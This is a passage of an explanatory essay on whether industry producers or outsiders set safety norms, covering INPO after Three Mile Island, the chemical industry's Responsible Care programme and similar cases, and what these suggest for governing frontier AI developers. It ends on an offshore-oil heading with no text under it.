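# Who sets safety norms: producers and outsiders in other industries, and what carries over to frontier AI

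## What does it mean for a safety norm to come from producers or from outsiders?

A safety norm is a practice that people expect firms in an industry to follow to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. For example, airline crews read through a checklist before takeoff, and software companies fix a reported flaw within weeks. Somebody had to propose each practice, write it down and make firms follow it, and who did this has varied greatly between industries. In American nuclear power, the plant operators took on much of this work after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, through their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Underwriters Laboratories, a testing house backed by fire insurers, took on the work for electrical goods.

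The difference now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Some of these companies give influence as a reason for building the models. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to address the social effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It issued new principles in 2026 with less emphasis on AGI, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says that commercial success gives the company more impact on "policy issues and industry norms". Supporters of this reasoning add that regulators listen to a major firm before an activist, and that rivals copy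 competitors they fear losing to.

The companies rely only partly on this argument. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defended work at the frontier mainly on research grounds, because the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Someone could accept both claims and still doubt that a developer should set norms for other developers.

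Critics of leaving safety norms to producers appeal to the history of other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that public companies do not audit their own accounts, and backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license outside experts to judge AI companies' safety frameworks. It overstated the case by saying that every other high-stakes industry already relies on such independent institutions, since many of INPO's inspectors came from the industry they inspected. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* makes the narrower claim that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power all set standards before their safety science was mature. If so, people writing rules for AI need not wait for developers to finish the science. Even Anthropic, a leading developer, has moved some way toward the critics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued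 in June 2026 that the best comparison for AI is with cars, airplanes and drugs, and that the US should model its AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration.

If people who built nothing set the safety norms in other industries, then "we must build in order to shape the norms" is a weak reason to build frontier AI.

### Producers, outsiders and joint bodies

A producer is a firm that makes or operates the hazardous product, or a body that such firms control. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines are both producers. INPO has never run a reactor, but it counts as a producer because reactor operators fund and govern it. INPO is also a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that producers fund and that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. The standards body that AI companies are planning would also be a producer for as long as those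 companies controlled it.

An outsider is anyone who shapes the norm without making or operating the product, such as an insurer, tester, campaigner, researcher, legislator or regulator. Outsiders can still depend on producers. A testing laboratory funded by fees from the manufacturers whose goods it tests is an outsider, though perhaps a compromised one.

A joint body is a group in which producers and government decide on safety measures together. US commercial aviation has had one since the late 1990s.

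### Four jobs inside one phrase

"Setting a norm" covers at least four jobs: warning of the danger, writing the rule, checking compliance and punishing breaches. One party can do all four, but several parties often share them.

Both producers and outsiders shaped the safety rules for baby cribs in the United States. In 1998 a toddler named Danny Keysar died in Chicago when a portable crib collapsed around his neck, five years after that model was recalled. His parents, Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar, founded a campaign group, Kids In Danger, and Congress named part of a 2008 law that tightened the rules for children's products after Danny. Campaigners raised the alarm, but a committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, wrote the technical standard. Crib makers sit on that committee alongside testing laboratories and consumer advocates. The federal Consumer Product Safety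 Commission adopted the ASTM text largely unchanged and made it binding in 2011. Laboratories accepted by the Commission check the cribs, though the manufacturers pay them. When a crib fails, the Commission can seek a recall or a fine.

Bereaved parents, manufacturers, laboratories and a federal agency can each claim a share in setting the safety norm for cribs. It is more useful to ask which of them did which job, and how well, than to argue over which one set the norm.

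The same split helps clarify the dispute over AI. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that ties the strength of its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as firms that had put similar approaches into practice. That is some evidence that a producer can write a rule which other producers take up, although the claim comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it. Steven Adler, in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), noted that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. He granted that competition pushes firms to fix faults that annoy customers, but objected that pressure to be safer does not get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Of the four jobs, Anthropic's example bears on writing the rule. It does not show who checks the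 firms that copy the rule, or who punishes a firm that does not copy it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It says that regulation of frontier models needs a process for setting standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a mechanism to ensure compliance. It calls self-regulation an important first step but thinks it unlikely to be enough. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the view that producers cannot do every job has had support inside these companies since at least 2023.

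### The governance triangle

A standard way for scholars of international business to sort such schemes is to place them on a triangle, as Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal did in a book chapter, *The Governance Triangle* (2009). States are at one corner, firms at another and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the third. Each scheme is a dot whose position shows roughly how much influence each group has over it. Germany's "Blue Angel" label for environmentally sound products, from 1978, is near the state corner, and a clothing company's own supplier code is near the firm corner. The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, is in the middle because all three groups took part in it.

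Abbott and Snidal's companion article, *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance*, covers only voluntary standards of business conduct on worker rights, human rights and the environment. It excludes standards like those that set the size of a plug, which need little policing because each firm gains by matching the others. A costly precaution is different, because each firm would rather leave it to the others. The article lists five regulatory functions: making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, adjudicating compliance and imposing sanctions. The list leaves out raising the alarm, which is a real omission for safety because so many safety rules begin with an accident.

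The triangle is most useful for explaining why one group alone tends to struggle. Robert Gorwa, a political scientist who applied it to social media companies, explained why in *The platform governance triangle* (2019). A scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry out its decisions. Firms have the expertise and the capacity, but they are motivated by profit. NGOs can be independent and press for strict standards, but they cannot implement anything without the firms' cooperation. States have money and legal power, but they rely on company managers to carry out their orders. Abbott and Snidal concluded that "no actor group, even the advanced democratic state" has everything that regulation across borders requires.

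Producers who dislike an outsider's norm can issue their own instead of openly fighting it, as happened in forestry. In 1993 a coalition of NGOs, firms and academics founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber to fairly strong standards. Gorwa recounts that a group of companies soon launched a rival label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, on terms that suited them better. Customers then saw two labels in shops, and critics called the companies' label greenwashing.

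A "voluntary" scheme is not always voluntary. Technology companies signed European codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation that were not legally binding, but Gorwa points out that companies faced the threat of legislation when they agreed to such codes. A scheme can be run mainly by firms and still exist because of pressure from a government that has no formal role in it.

The triangle sorts parties by what kind of organisation they are, which is awkward for safety norms because an insurer is a firm and would share a corner with the manufacturer whose products it tests. Their interests are close to opposite, since the manufacturer gains from a sale and the insurer pays when there is a fire. The division between producers and outsiders separates them, but it puts regulators, campaigners and insurers in one very mixed group.

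### Free riding, shared reputation and capture

Three forces come up again and again in the cases.

A free rider is a firm that benefits from other firms' precautions without paying for its own. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and a precaution costs the firm that takes it $3 million. The precaution makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $1 million to each of the ten firms. The industry gains $10 million from each $3 million precaution, but the firm that takes it loses $2 million, so no firm takes the precaution unless something compels it to.

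Shared reputation means that one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry, because the public often cannot tell careful operators from careless ones and a frightened legislature may not try to distinguish them. This gives careful firms a reason to police careless ones, but it also gives every firm a reason to keep quiet about near misses.

Capture occurs when a rule-setter or inspector serves the firms it is meant to check. It seldom requires a bribe, because an inspector who depends on those firms for fees, information or a future job already has reason to go easy on them. Government agencies can be captured as well as private auditors, so moving rule-setting or inspection from producers to outsiders does not rule out capture.

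### The cases

The table lists the main historical cases and who did each job. The entries are simplified, and each date is that of the scheme or law, which may come years after the event that prompted it.

| Case | Date | Triggering event | Raised the alarm | Wrote the rule | Checked compliance | Punished breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods (Underwriters Laboratories) | 1894 | Electrical fires; fire risk at Chicago's 1893 World's Fair | Fire insurers | The laboratory and insurers' associations | The laboratory | Insurers, through premiums and refusals |
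| US motor vehicle safety law | 1966 | Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* | Nader, physicians, senators | Congress, then a federal agency | Carmakers certified their own cars; the agency tested samples | The agency and the courts |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | 1979 | Three Mile Island accident | A presidential commission | INPO, alongside federal rules | INPO teams, with staff from other plants | Fellow chief executives; federal regulator in reserve |
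| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | 1988 in the US | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Victims, campaigners, press | The industry's trade association | Member firms, on themselves | Almost nobody in the early years |
| Software flaws | From 1993 | Vendors left reported flaws unfixed | Independent researchers | Researchers and coordination centres | Researchers | Researchers, by publishing the flaw |
| Insurers' crash tests | 1995 | No single accident; federal tests missed off-centre frontal crashes | Insurers' researchers | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | The same institute | Car buyers, by choosing better-rated models |
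| Commercial aviation (joint body) | 1997 | Two US airliner crashes in 1996 | A White House commission | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators together | The joint body, from shared flight data | Federal regulator, for binding rules only |

Fire insurers and software researchers each did all four jobs, but producers did not do all four in any row of the table. Producers wrote the rules in nuclear power and chemicals but did not raise the alarm in either case. Some of this pattern may reflect gaps in the record, since public histories tend to start with the disaster and leave out the engineer who warned a manager years earlier. Frontier AI looks unusual because its developers have warned loudly about their own product, and Amodei has also asked for binding rules from outside.

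### Why famous cases mislead

Seven cases are a small sample, and its bias is a bigger problem than its size. People remember schemes that worked or failed spectacularly, but few people write the history of ordinary failures, in which a group holds some meetings, publishes some principles and dissolves.

Gorwa describes one of these, a project called Clean IT that five European governments sponsored in 2010. The private sector was to lead the project in finding ways to keep terrorist content offline. Early proposals included making every platform require real names. Civil society groups objected, and the project ended. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which gathered about fifty outside groups to advise the company, lasted longer, but it published almost nothing about its work and Twitter dissolved it in 2022. Neither effort is likely to appear in a list of precedents for AI.

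The distortion can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 schemes worked, and historians wrote up all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures. Someone who read every account would find that two thirds of the 15 schemes covered had succeeded, when the true success rate was one in ten.

A second bias is toward disasters. When an industry adopts a sensible precaution early and then has no accident, there is little to write about. A list of famous cases therefore makes it seem that safety norms need a catastrophe to form. That impression may be partly accurate and partly a result of what people choose to write about.

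These cases are still useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and argued that a comparison can be instructive even when the two fields differ a great deal. For example, we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But a handful of celebrated cases cannot show how often safety schemes succeed. Measuring that requires comparing firms in a scheme with similar firms outside it. Such comparisons are rare, and Responsible Care is one of the few schemes in the table that researchers have studied this way.

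## How did nuclear operators come to police one another after Three Mile Island?

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation left the site, but the reactor never ran again.

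A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators at first made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Nobody passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission blamed both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant's owner had trained its control room staff to the NRC's standards, but the Kemeny Commission thought those standards "shallow", as Time's *Energy* reported. Its findings on the regulator, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, added that the sheer number of federal rules encouraged companies to focus narrowly on meeting them. The Kemeny Commission therefore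 recommended that the regulator set strict standards and said that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

The commission reported in October 1979. In December the utilities founded INPO.

### Inspections, grades and the chief executives' meeting

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how INPO worked when 26 utilities ran the 104 US reactors at 66 sites.

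A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. About a third were permanent INPO inspectors and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and about two more writing up and reviewing the results. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because a plant can meet every item on one and still run badly.

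Inspectors on loan took good ideas back to their employers. INPO also matched industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them the grade of every site. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

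INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes, where the Kemeny Commission had found federal standards weak. A former NRC official told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

Insurance premiums add a financial incentive to the peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions to their power. NEIL's staff can read the plants' grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and as of 2011 no utility had tried.

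INPO cannot close a plant. The NRC can, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular site.

### Peach Bottom

INPO built its reputation at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, and it later entered the public record.

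INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 he met both executives privately about a control rod error, because the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants. The company started two improvement programmes, and INPO raised the grade to a 4 in late 1986.

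Meanwhile, operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional, and they reported what they saw to the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered a shutdown a week later. The NRC (1988) told Congress that shift supervisors and operations managers had known about the sleeping. Witnesses in the company's own investigation described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

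According to Pate's chronology, INPO warned the company for more than two years through a private letter, private meetings and the lowest possible grade, but operators continued to sleep on duty. The NRC acted after the contract engineers' reports. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the chronology suggests they played a smaller role.

INPO had more effect once the plant had closed. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the operators. INPO told a committee of the company's directors that the trouble came from headquarters, and a panel of industry advisers agreed. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. Pate complained in his letter that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable for the failure, and he asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the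 NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could not dismiss them itself, but it could tell those with power over the company that its managers were at fault.

### Why the utilities agreed

Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, gave the best-known explanation in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Industry officials told him that before 1979 each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, utility executives realised that another meltdown at any plant could turn the public and Congress against every utility, which gave each one a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

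Fear for a shared reputation can also encourage companies to keep quiet. Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle, and they did.

Fear made utilities want better plants, but Rees also credited the improvement to the professional culture that INPO built, which spelled out each plant worker's responsibilities. Much of that culture came from the US Navy's nuclear programme. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. Rees and Neil Gunningham later argued that the system needed the threat of tougher government regulation to keep going.

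Unlike companies in many industries, most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so one that shared a good maintenance method rarely helped a competitor.

### The shared bill, and the insurers who were already there

Federal law had already tied the operators together financially. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance for harm to the public and limited their total liability. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, a 1975 amendment requires every reactor operator in the country to pay part of the excess, however carefully it runs its own plants.

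This arrangement was in place for a little over three years before Three Mile Island, and the operators did not set up an effective system of self-policing in that time. Trout points out that companies owe the shared payment only after a disaster, which may never happen, so they can easily ignore it. NEIL, by contrast, charges its premiums in advance.

Sceptics of insurance also object that American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, already covered the plant's liability to the public in 1979, and the accident happened anyway. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concedes that they have a point. But he replies that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the pool, and that the pool makes a real effort to monitor its customers.

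The pool may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A fleet of 70 reactors would have an accident about every six years at the first rate and every 286 years at the second. A 1992 review of the accident record was closer to the insurers' estimate. However, the 1981 study appeared after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident.

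Trout suggests that ownership made the difference. The utilities own NEIL and share its losses, so they have more reason to police one another than they do under the pool, which outside insurers own. That is plausible, but NEIL appeared at about the same time as INPO and a stricter regulator, when the industry was frightened, and we cannot separate the effects of these factors by studying one accident. The sceptics are right, more narrowly, that having an insurer did not ensure that the crew at Three Mile Island heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

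### Did safety improve, and was it INPO's doing?

Plants became much more reliable. The median US plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). In 2000 the median was zero for the third year running. These shutdowns usually mean that something has gone wrong, so having fewer is a good sign for safety. The median capability factor, roughly the share of its full output that a plant is able to produce, rose from 62.7 to 91.1 percent over the same period. The average capacity factor, the share that plants actually produce, reached 93.4 percent in 2018.

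The trend is too large to be a matter of presentation, even though the figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby. A better reason for caution is that the figures measure routine trouble, and meltdowns are too rare to measure directly. The median can also be zero even if a few plants are very bad.

INPO often gets much of the credit for improvements in nuclear safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and researchers have no non-members to compare with the members.

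In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Khan (1998) simulated how information flows through the industry and linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that plants in the simulation had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output because of INPO's work. This shows that the proposed mechanism could produce the improvement, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism did so, because the result depends on the modeller's assumptions about how plants learn.

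The regulator is the most obvious rival explanation. In a review ten years after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described substantial changes in its own practices as well as the industry's. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that were reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events, which is some evidence that government scrutiny helps. This is a correlation, though it held when the analysis controlled for many other differences between plants.

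Profit may also have given operators a reason to improve safety. When states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned money only by selling power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. She found that safety improved at the plants that were sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) listed fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions. She argued that a plant in a competitive market loses a great deal of money whenever it stops, so its owner has good reason to prevent the faults that stop it. She warned that this depends on a regulator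 strong enough to shut unsafe plants.

The size of the effect is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

Even if Hausman is right, the sales cannot explain most of the improvement since 1980. The median sale was in 2001, when the typical plant already had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Her study weakens the idea that INPO explains everything, because one group of plants improved more than the other even though both belonged to INPO. INPO and the NRC remain the main explanations for the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s. They worked on the same plants in the same years, and nobody has measured their separate contributions.

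### Secrecy, a near miss and the start-ups

INPO keeps its grades from the public. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant to admit its faults, and INPO removes the plant's name before sharing a lesson with other operators. But it also means that people who live near a reactor cannot find out what grade it received. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. American Nuclear Insurers provides a partial check on the grades because it rates plants separately to set its premiums. Trout cites data showing that the insurer's ratings correlate with INPO's safety index and with NRC reports.

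Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, showed in 2002 how much the system could miss. Workers repairing cracked nozzles found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, although INPO's teams visited regularly and the NRC had inspectors at the plant. INPO had not given any plant its lowest grade, a 5, since the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse cannot have had that grade while the hole was growing.

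The newest problem is that some companies may not join INPO. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The pilot aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July.

The companies' reasons varied. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, and that there were questions about fitting INPO's model to smaller reactors. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and four other companies did not say. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, thought newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits. INPO's Jeff Place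 told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, but that argument means little to a company without a working reactor.

The number is low partly because these companies are young. Many would-be developers have designs only on paper. INPO already had 11 reactor vendors in the programme and confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Insurers may also push the start-ups to join, since they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

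An accident at a start-up outside INPO could still hurt every operator inside it. The NRC also plans fewer inspections at power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. A start-up that stayed out of INPO could then face less checking from both its peers and the government.

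## When has self-policing by producers failed?

American chemical companies had much the same motive to police one another as the nuclear operators did, but they gave themselves weaker tools. In December 1984 a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked toxic gas over the city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

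The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started. The association launched it in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

### What members promised

The association required every member company to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as process safety, pollution and relations with neighbours. The codes prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, and King and Lenox noted that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

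Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by the company's chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any single member was doing. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

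The association did tighten the programme. From 1994 members could ask an outside team to verify their management systems, though the team checked only whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan would work. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and it began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000, when the programme was more than ten years old, the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. This was closer to INPO's practice of having its president read out plant grades to the chief executives.

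### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the programme because Congress had also responded to Bhopal, in 1986, by ordering factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures as the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

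Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies that polluted more than similar firms. With the programme in place after 1990, members' emissions fell only about 2 percentage points a year faster than before, while non-members' fell about 11 points faster. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have shifted public attention to the companies outside it.

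King and Lenox also found that members had made less progress since 1990 than non-members, relative to the norm for their branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress even if its programme had caused none of it.

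King and Lenox explained the failure by contrasting the chemical industry with a fishing community. Overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, but pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation. Their association could protect that reputation by changing what people thought of the industry, which may be cheaper than changing the plants.

### Which companies join

A scheme that cannot expel anyone may attract the companies with the most to hide, which economists call adverse selection. Membership could help a company after an accident, for instance, by letting it tell a court that it had followed accepted practice.

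Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for adverse selection in four trade associations' programmes, using a sample of over 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises the results. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Expulsion is a plausible explanation, but four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between them.

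Lenox also argued that careful companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed in Responsible Care alongside careless ones because they were so large, and so closely identified with chemicals, that they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation than from other members' free riding. He thought the programme would probably have collapsed without such companies.

Adverse selection makes any comparison of members with non-members hard to interpret. If the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution joined for cover, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose that local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey pushes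 Dow into Responsible Care. A Dow plant in Louisiana then joins too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana, so its record is better evidence of what membership does.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled about four years of progress. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with estimates ranging from a cut of 2 percent to a rise of 12 percent. The size of the harm depends on the data and the method, but neither version found a meaningful benefit.

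### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a benefit when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

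The estimated benefit in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joined. Before the correction, according to slides for a talk on the work, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants and non-members had 1.12. The correction implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at plants outside it. Member plants may well have been more dangerous, but that is a very large gap. The main result was also not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone was not significant even at 10 percent.

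A simpler method, which matched members with non-members that looked similar in the data, gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculated that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that Responsible Care could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents are cheaper to prevent and cost a company more when they happen. Much of plant safety depends on whether senior managers pay attention to it. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings, and it made plants audit their own safety. Workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to be hurt. Companies with fewer accidents could also expect lower insurance and legal costs.

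Cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process. The law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company that spent money to release less of them might get nothing back. Peer pressure seems to have been enough only where safety was already profitable.

The study only partly supports self-policing. Most of the accidents it covered were the kind a plant's owner would want to avoid anyway, and a disaster on the scale of Bhopal is too rare to show up in 14 years of American data.

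### The threat of enforcement

Government inspectors can make a company's promises to regulate itself more reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment.

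Those two results are compatible if a company under direct threat makes a promise mainly to remove the threat. A company that promises more freely is likelier to mean it, and regular inspections then make the promise harder to forget. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which weakens the case that self-policing will reform an industry's worst firms. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

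King and Lenox thought that INPO did better than Responsible Care partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it and because nuclear operators were few and competed little. They proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press. These outsiders also need information. King and Lenox had public data on one of the most closely measured industries in the country, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

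The chemical industry eventually accepted part of the argument. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who answered the criticism for the association, said that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required outside certification of members' management systems. According to a federal report that King later cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. The pollution and accident studies all stop by 2001, so they assess Responsible Care without compulsory certification and don't show how well the later version works.

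### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

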